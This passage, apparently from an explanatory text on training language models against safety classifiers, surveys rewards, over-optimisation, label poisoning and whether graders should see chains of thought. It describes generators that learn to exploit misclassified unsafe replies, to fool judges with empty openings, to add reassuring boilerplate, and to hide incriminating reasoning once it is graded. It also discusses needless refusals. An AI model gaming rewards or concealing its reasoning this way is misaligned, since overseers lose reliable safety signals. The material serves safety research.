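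OpenAI replaced much of the human labelling with written rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model check whether simple statements about each reply were true, such as that it contained an apology or judged the user. They added a weighted sum of the results to an ordinary helpfulness reward, so that training favoured compliance, a brief refusal or a sympathetic refusal, depending on the request. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that penalises both unsafe replies and over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

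### Rewarding refusals by the label of the prompt

A recent method leaves out the reply-level safety classifier altogether. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, labelled each training prompt as harmful or harmless and searched the final answer for refusal phrases. The reward is

$$\rho=\begin{cases}f+a\,v & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ f-a\,v+\max(\tilde h,0) & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

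The format term f rewards a reply that has a section of safety reasoning followed by an answer. The value of v is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the value of a sets the size of the reward or penalty. The last term is a helpfulness score, normalised within the group, and refusals do not receive it.

The helpfulness term has a floor of zero, which keeps the generator from learning to refuse when it can't answer well. Suppose a is 1, and a clumsy answer to a harmless question has a normalised helpfulness of −1.4. The answer would earn 0.4 less than a refusal without the floor, but it earns 1 more with it.

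Zhang and colleagues trained with PPO, which is older than GRPO and trains a separate network to predict rewards. Fewer than 200 training steps produced large changes. In the table, PAIR is an automated attack that adapts its prompts to the target model.

| Model | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Successful attacks, PAIR | Harmless questions answered | Change in mathematics score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
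| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 |

Attacks became much less successful on all three models. But *AlphaAlign* goes too far in claiming to break the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the Llama model lost 8.3 points in mathematics and the larger Qwen model refused more harmless questions. The attack results may also somewhat overstate the improvement in safety, because the evaluation searched for refusals before applying Llama Guard, a test the reward used too.

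On a harmful prompt, this reward scores a safe reply no higher than a dangerous answer if the safe reply steers the user towards help without using a refusal phrase. Only a reward that depends on what the reply contains can distinguish the two, and a reply-level classifier can provide one.

### A reward for degrees of harm

Jiang and colleagues tried to make a classifier more informative as a reward. Their model starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accepts a written policy in its input and learns two tasks together. One is the ordinary verdict of safe or unsafe. In the other, it scores the same conversation under a strict and a lenient version of the policy. If ℓ is the log-odds that the reply is safe, the loss for the second task is

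$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\ell_{\text{lenient}}-\ell_{\text{strict}}-m\big)$$

The loss is low when the reply looks safer under the lenient policy by more than the margin m. (The formula in the paper has the two policies in the opposite order, which would train the reverse and is presumably a misprint.)

To write the policies, a language model lists kinds of violation within a category such as violence and ranks them by severity. It then writes some versions of the category that forbid only the most severe kinds and others that forbid most kinds. Language models do not always follow such instructions, so Jiang and colleagues kept a pair of versions only if a statistical test indicated that the version meant to be stricter flagged over 95% of what the more lenient one flagged. They inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85 had the intended order of strictness.

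In this training, the model compares one reply under two policies, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to compare several replies under one policy. The skill seems to transfer at least partly. On pairs of replies from the Safe RLHF data, the model picked the safer reply 76.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original Llama model and 59.4% for Llama Guard 3. Part of that lead must come from training on other Safe RLHF pairs.

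In the reinforcement learning test, Jiang and colleagues took the safety reward either from their own model, from Llama Guard 3 or from the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used REINFORCE++ to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with little safety training, under policies for settings such as a film production company and a language-learning service. The reward was the product of the safety score and a helpfulness score, minus a KL penalty. REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over a whole batch of prompts, so a group of nearly identical scores does not produce large advantages.

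They also tested reward distillation, an offline method. It samples 100 replies per prompt, pairs some of the best with some of the worst, and trains the generator until its preference between them matches the gap in reward. The table averages the published results over five policies. The combined score rewards replies that are both safe and helpful.

| Training | Source of the safety reward | Safety (0 to 1) | Helpfulness | Combined score |
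|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE++ | Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| REINFORCE++ | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| REINFORCE++ | Jiang and colleagues' model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |
| Reward distillation | Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 |
| Reward distillation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 |
| Reward distillation | Jiang and colleagues' model | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 |

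Jiang and colleagues' model gave the best combined score with both methods, but under REINFORCE++ its lead came from helpfulness. The unmodified Llama model produced the safer generator under all five policies. Jiang and colleagues consider it overly conservative, which may be right for a film company, but a developer worried about serious harm might prefer it. The Llama Guard averages are less certain because its REINFORCE++ results are identical for two policies, and one set may be a copying error.

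A better comparison holds the emphasis on safety constant. For the policy of an Arab book publisher, Jiang and colleagues scaled their model's log-odds to vary how much safety counted. At a given level of safety, their model led to more helpful replies than the competing reward models did. This result supports the idea that graded scores help, but it covers only one policy.

### Restarting from unsafe reasoning

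A reasoning model that starts planning a harmful answer can still refuse at the end. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier in two places to train the model to refuse more reliably in such cases.

A streaming guard from the Qwen3Guard family monitors the generator's reasoning during training. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, the program cuts the text at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning. The generator later continues from that beginning and receives a reward only for the final reply. The store has a fixed size and discards its oldest entries, so the generator trains on its recent mistakes.

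The reward for the final reply is binary. On a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 if the reply is safe. On a harmless prompt, the reply must also not refuse. The optimiser is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every reply has the same reward. The training set has 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts.

The next table compares this method with three alternatives. Plain DAPO uses the same reward but always starts from the prompt. RECAP also trains the generator to recover, but from a fixed set of unsafe beginnings. STAR-1 fine-tunes the generator on safe reasoning from a larger model, without reinforcement learning. The WildJailbreak and Fortress columns show the share of attacks that the generator withstood.

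| Generator | Training | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Harmless prompts answered | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 48.1% | 49.6% | 91.2% | 51.9% |
| | STAR-1 | 75.0% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| | DAPO | 70.5% | 66.4% | 95.2% | 50.2% |
| | RECAP | 74.9% | 69.5% | 94.0% | 52.1% |
| | Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 82.4% | 96.4% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% | 60.0% |
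| | STAR-1 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| | DAPO | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| | RECAP | 80.2% | 62.5% | 96.2% | 62.1% |
| | Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 62.3% |

The results for plain DAPO are good evidence that a simple binary reward can work. Training with plain DAPO made both generators considerably safer without making either much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The condition against refusals probably explains much of this result, since a reward based only on safety would have encouraged the generators to refuse everything. Fine-tuning with STAR-1 gave comparable protection on some tests but caused far more needless refusals, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by 14 points.

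The source of the practice material also matters. RECAP's fixed beginnings added little to plain DAPO and slightly hurt Qwen3-8B, while practice on the generator's own mistakes helped both models. But on a set of attacks that hide harmful intent inside benign-looking reasoning, the DeepSeek-Qwen model withstood only 23.5% with Self-ReSET, up from 3.0% with plain DAPO.

Self-ReSET's objective has no KL penalty, yet the mathematics scores held up. A developer may therefore not need the penalty when training is short and half the prompts are ordinary requests. Longer training gives the generator more time to learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

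### Checking the judge against answers with a known solution

Self-ReSET still depends on a model to judge whether each reply is safe. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, use more reliable rewards to stabilise this kind of judgement. They present the same harmful request in several forms. Some, such as multiple-choice questions, have a strict format, so a simple rule can check the answer. Others phrase the request as a jailbreak and ask for free text, which a language model has to judge.

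A safe generator should do equally well on all the forms. The obvious method is to penalise the squared gap between the average rewards, but the generator could close a gap between 0.9 on multiple choice and 0.5 on free text by letting both drift to 0.7. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the multiple-choice result, which they call the anchor, as a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{gap}}=\big(\bar\rho_{\text{free}}-\bar\rho_{\text{anchor}}\big)^2$$

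The training program holds the anchor's average constant when calculating the update, so the extra term can change only the free-text replies. GRPO supplies the rest of the update for all the forms. If free text scores 0.5 and the anchor 0.9, the extra term makes the high-scoring free-text replies more likely. If free text scores 0.9 and the anchor 0.6, it makes them less likely, on the assumption that the judge scores them too generously.

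Wang and colleagues report that the method raised accuracy across groups of related prompts by 12.71% and consistency on unfamiliar material by 33.49%. These figures come from work on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, so they don't measure how many harmful replies the method prevented. Consistency is also a weak measure of safety by itself, because a generator that complies with every version of a harmful request is consistent.

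The assumption about the judge can also be wrong. A generator might write safe replies 90% of the time but answer only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, perhaps because it handles the format badly. The judge's high scores would then be correct, but the extra term would discourage safe replies.

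## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against the classifier

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common, whether they are safe or misclassified. A classifier can therefore be accurate on the replies a generator writes before training and still be a poor training target, because training changes which replies the generator writes.

### How a 1% error can take over

Suppose that 80% of a generator's replies are safe and get a reward of 1. Another 19% are unsafe and get a reward of 0 because the classifier catches them. The last 1% are unsafe replies that the classifier misses. People find these more appealing than the safe replies, so a helpfulness score raises their reward to 2. The classifier has 95% recall and no false positives, which would be an excellent result for a real safety classifier.

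At the optimum of the previous section's objective, each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(ρ/β) and rescaled, so the missed replies end up with a share of

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{2/\beta}}{0.80\,e^{1/\beta}+0.19+0.01\,e^{2/\beta}}$$

A smaller β means a weaker KL penalty and therefore stronger optimisation.

| β | Safe | Unsafe, caught | Unsafe, missed | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
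| Before training | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 89.2% | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 35.0% | 0.06% | 64.9% | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 99.6% | 2.00 |

The true share of unsafe replies falls from 20% to about 10% at a β of 0.68 and then rises, but a developer who watched only the average reward would see steady progress.

The missed replies take over only because they score higher than the safe ones. If both had a reward of 1, the missed replies could never exceed 1 in 81, or 1.2%. In this example the extra reward comes from helpfulness, but it could also come from the classifier, if it were slightly more confident that some type of unsafe reply is safe than that ordinary safe replies are.

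The formula describes the end point of training, and a short run may stop well before it. The generator also has to write a reply before training can reinforce it. An error that occurs in 1% of replies appears in about 8% of groups of eight, which is often enough for the generator to learn from it. An error that occurs once in a million replies may never appear in a short run, so a classifier that seems safe to train against can fail in a longer one.

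Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

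$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The true score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls, even as the score used to train the language model keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and use the term reward hacking when a model exploits a particular flaw. The peak was generally higher when the reward model was larger or had more training data. The experiment measured general quality, so the curve for a safety classifier could have a different shape.

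### Needless refusals and reassuring phrases

A classifier's false positives also teach the generator to avoid harmless answers. Jiang and colleagues tested how guards react to harmless compliance by giving them the reply "Sure." followed by the user's own request. On OR-Bench, a set of requests for measuring over-refusal, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 46.9, compared with 83.1 for Jiang and colleagues' own reward model. F1 also counts missed harmful requests, so the low score does not show how many of the errors were false alarms. Another limitation is that the test replies contain no real answer.

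Jiang and colleagues' reward model also does not fully follow changes in its written policy. Under a strict policy, it flagged 84.3% of replies that each violated a single category. When they deleted the relevant category, it still flagged about 72%. The rate fell to about 14% only when the policy explicitly allowed the content. A film company that deleted the violence category might therefore still train its generator to avoid most violent scenes.

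Jiang and colleagues argue that poorly calibrated rewards can make online training collapse towards refusals. Their results with the unmodified Llama model as the safety reward partly fit this explanation. Under the film company's policy, the generator trained by reinforcement learning was safer than the one trained by the offline method (0.87 against 0.80) but much less helpful (3.49 against 4.54). But under the language-learning policy, it was both less safe and less helpful. A collapse into refusals should have kept safety high. Jiang and colleagues don't report refusal rates in the main results, and they acknowledge that they did not study reward hacking directly.

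Generators can also learn phrases that sound safe. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot on a reward model that had learned from another model's judgements of harmlessness. When they trained for too long, the chatbot added boilerplate to most of its replies to provocative messages, for example telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The phrase is harmless, but it takes the place of a reply to what the user said.

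Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges of which content was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. They did not train a generator against these judges. But if an apology raises the score of a harmful answer, a model can learn to add one through reinforcement learning, without anyone designing an attack.

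In other fields, generators have learned to exploit model judges during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed run in which a language model judged whether answers to reasoning problems were correct. The generator learned to write a short opening that promised a solution and then stop, because the judge often accepted this as a correct answer. Safety classifiers have a different task, so this result doesn't show how often the same thing happens to them.

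Longer training may also uncover subtler flaws. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers report what they describe as anecdotal evidence that their agents discovered more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as reinforcement learning was scaled up.

### How a few hundred labels can change the reward

Some of a reward model's errors come from its training labels, and a small number of labels can have a large effect. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and then looked for the pairs with the strongest safety signal.

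Shi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected replies and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety, which left 32. They then ranked the pairs of replies by how clearly these features separated the two, swapped the labels on the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models.

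The table shows RewardBench scores for the model with 1 billion parameters. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score.

| Labels swapped | How the pairs were chosen | Safety | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | At random | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.5% | By safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5% | At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% | By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

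Shi and colleagues deliberately chose about 500 pairs and swapped their labels. This lowered the safety score by 9 points but hardly affected the chat score, so a developer who checked only general quality would not have noticed. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 8 points from the same change. Random mistakes did little harm to safety, but annotators who consistently misunderstood one rule could also mislabel many similar pairs.

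The same ranking can help clean the data. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety ranking, the smaller model's score rose from 92.3 to 94.2. Some of that gain may be chance, since swapping 0.5% of the labels at random also raised the score by 0.9 points. They did not train a generator on any of these reward models, so the effect on generated replies is unknown.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

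The KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimisation. In the invented example, raising β from 0.2 to 1 cuts the missed share from 65% to 3%. But the penalty applies to any change in the generator, good or bad, so it also holds back improvements. No value of β in the example brings the total unsafe share below 9.8%.

A KL penalty may also do little more than stopping training earlier would. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty let the language model score higher on the reward it was trained on but did not measurably improve its true score. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

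Early stopping requires a separate check on safety, because the training reward doesn't show when replies are becoming less safe. In the example, a developer would need people to label samples of replies during training, and would stop when the true unsafe share began to rise. A sample of 200 replies could reveal a rise from 11% to 65%, but could easily miss a rise from 10% to 11%. Rare, severe harms are even harder to track this way.

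### Several classifiers at once

A developer can instead train against several classifiers and use their lowest score as the reward. An unsafe reply then gets a high reward only if all of them miss it. Suppose a second classifier also misses 5% of unsafe replies, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Only 0.05% of the original generator's replies would be unsafe and missed by both. At a β of 0.2, optimisation would raise that share to 8.5%, compared with 65% for a single classifier. At a β of 0.1, it would still reach 93%, so the second classifier only delays the problem.

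If the second classifier missed half of the replies that the first one misses, the share at a β of 0.2 would be 48%. The number of classifiers therefore matters less than whether they make different mistakes. In experiments for *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) similarly found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking, and that it worked better when the models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacks survived because all the reward models made the same error. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that a jury of several judges was more robust than a single judge, but even the best jury remained sensitive to superficial wording.

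### Retraining the classifier on new replies

Over-optimisation makes a classifier's errors easier to find. In the example, about 10 of 1,000 replies from the original generator are unsafe but missed by the classifier. After training at a β of 0.2, about 650 are. The developer can have people label these replies, then add them to the classifier's training data before continuing.

Safe RLHF followed this kind of cycle, collecting new human judgements on its latest model's replies over three rounds. It had no comparison run that kept the old cost model for all three rounds, so it does not isolate the benefit of the new labels. Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by training it on empty openings labelled as wrong answers, and it then almost never accepted the openings they tested. That is good evidence that retraining can fix a known flaw, but the retrained judge may have other flaws that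 only more optimisation would reveal.

This approach also depends on annotators recognising the classifier's errors. If a dangerous chemistry answer looks harmless to the annotator too, the new label will repeat the classifier's mistake.

### Penalising refusals

A refusal penalty corrects one flaw in the reward. In the mosquito example from the previous section, the reward roughly doubled the odds of refusing. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for refusing a harmless request would instead cut those odds to about a sixth of their original value.

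Zhang and colleagues' results with plain DAPO, whose reward required answers to harmless prompts, suggest that penalising refusals of such prompts can work. But the developer has to know which prompts are harmless. If a dangerous request is mislabelled as harmless, the penalty encourages the generator to comply. If a program detects refusals by their wording, the generator can also avoid the penalty by giving a vague, unhelpful answer that contains none of the listed phrases. A helpfulness score can catch some of these answers, but it has errors of its own that the generator can exploit.

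### Evaluation by a judge outside the training loop

In 2020, Xu and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot looks perfect when the classifier that filters its replies also evaluates them, because every reply has already passed the test. If a different classifier evaluates the replies, the result depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are. Xu and colleagues therefore relied on people to judge their filtered chatbots.

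Their results show how much a classifier's judgements can differ from people's. The BlenderBot trained from scratch to change the subject failed in almost a third of the adversarial conversations, yet Dinan and colleagues' classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies to Reddit conversations. The adversarial conversations were harder, which explains part of the difference, but the low automatic score did not predict how the chatbot would do in them.

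A held-out judge, a model that takes no part in training, helps only to the extent that it catches unsafe replies the training classifier misses. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the unsafe replies that the classifier catches, but only 30% of those the classifier misses. In the invented example, the judge would flag 18.4% of replies before training and 19.5% after training at a β of 0.2. The developer would conclude that training had changed little, although the true share of unsafe replies had risen from 20% to 65%. Checking a random sample by hand would expose the problem.

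The judge also loses its independence if the developer uses it too often to choose between models. A developer who trains 50 generators and releases the one with the best score has selected partly for the judge's errors, even though the judge's scores were never used as a reward.

Outside evaluators can check whether a developer's tests have such gaps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given several organisations access to its internal models and systems. Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements were a response to political pressure and recent incidents, and the assessors have not yet reported.

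### Whether the grader should read the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, and developers disagree about whether a training classifier should score it. One argument for scoring it is that the chain of thought can contain dangerous information even when the final reply is a refusal, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. Another is that it can reveal a harmful plan that the reply conceals.

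The objection to grading the reasoning is that it can teach the generator to hide its plans. Suppose, adapting the invented example, that 19% of replies misbehave and reveal this in their reasoning, while 1% misbehave without revealing it. If only the revealed misbehaviour is penalised, and hidden misbehaviour earns a reward of 2, training favours hidden misbehaviour just as it favoured replies the classifier missed. The developer then fails to stop the misbehaviour and also loses the reasoning as a warning sign.

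OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* says the company has a policy against grading chains of thought when training reasoning models because it has shown that rewarding good-looking reasoning can lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The accompanying guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

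This rule has proved difficult to keep. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown graders the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

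Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error. The effect of exposure depends on what the grader rewarded and for how long, so exposure alone does not show that the models learned to hide anything.

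Some methods use the reasoning without rewarding it. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI showed a judge the reasoning when selecting examples for fine-tuning, but hid it during reinforcement learning. Self-ReSET, which restarts the generator from unsafe reasoning, also rewards only the final reply. A developer can also run a monitor on the reasoning without using the monitor's output in the reward.

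None of these arrangements removes the pressure completely. The same weights produce the reasoning and the reply, so a reward for innocent-looking replies could also make the reasoning look more innocent. And a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging problems is using the monitor to select the model.

### When the reward classifier is also the live filter

A developer who already has a good guard may want to use it first as the reward and then as the filter on the finished generator. The trained generator triggers the filter less often, so users see fewer blocked replies. In the invented example with a β of 1, the filter would block 7.8% of replies instead of 19%.

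The disadvantage is that most of the unsafe replies left after training are ones this filter can't detect. The next table continues the example. Its last column assumes a different filter, which catches 95% of the unsafe replies that the training classifier detects, 95% of those it misses, and blocks no safe replies.

| β | Unsafe before filtering | Caught by the same classifier | Unsafe after the same classifier | Unsafe after a different one |
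|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 20.0% | 95% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 72% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 26% | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 65.0% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 8.5% |

Training the generator against the classifier at a β of 1 nearly halves its unsafe replies. But if the same classifier also filters the replies, users receive almost three times as many unsafe ones as they would without the training. With a different filter, the training halves the number of unsafe replies that users receive.

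The example is deliberately unfavourable, because the unsafe replies that the classifier misses receive more reward than the safe ones. If both received the same reward, using the classifier for both training and filtering would make the system less likely to block a reply, but the unsafe share of delivered replies would stay the same.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that the company depends less on any single one. Applying this to a reward and a filter requires classifiers that make different errors, and classifiers built separately can still share errors. Jiang and colleagues' reward model and the reward models in *SAFER*, for example, come from different teams and started from different versions of Llama, but all learned partly from WildGuard's training data. If one served as the reward and another as the filter, a consistent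 mistake in those labels could affect both.
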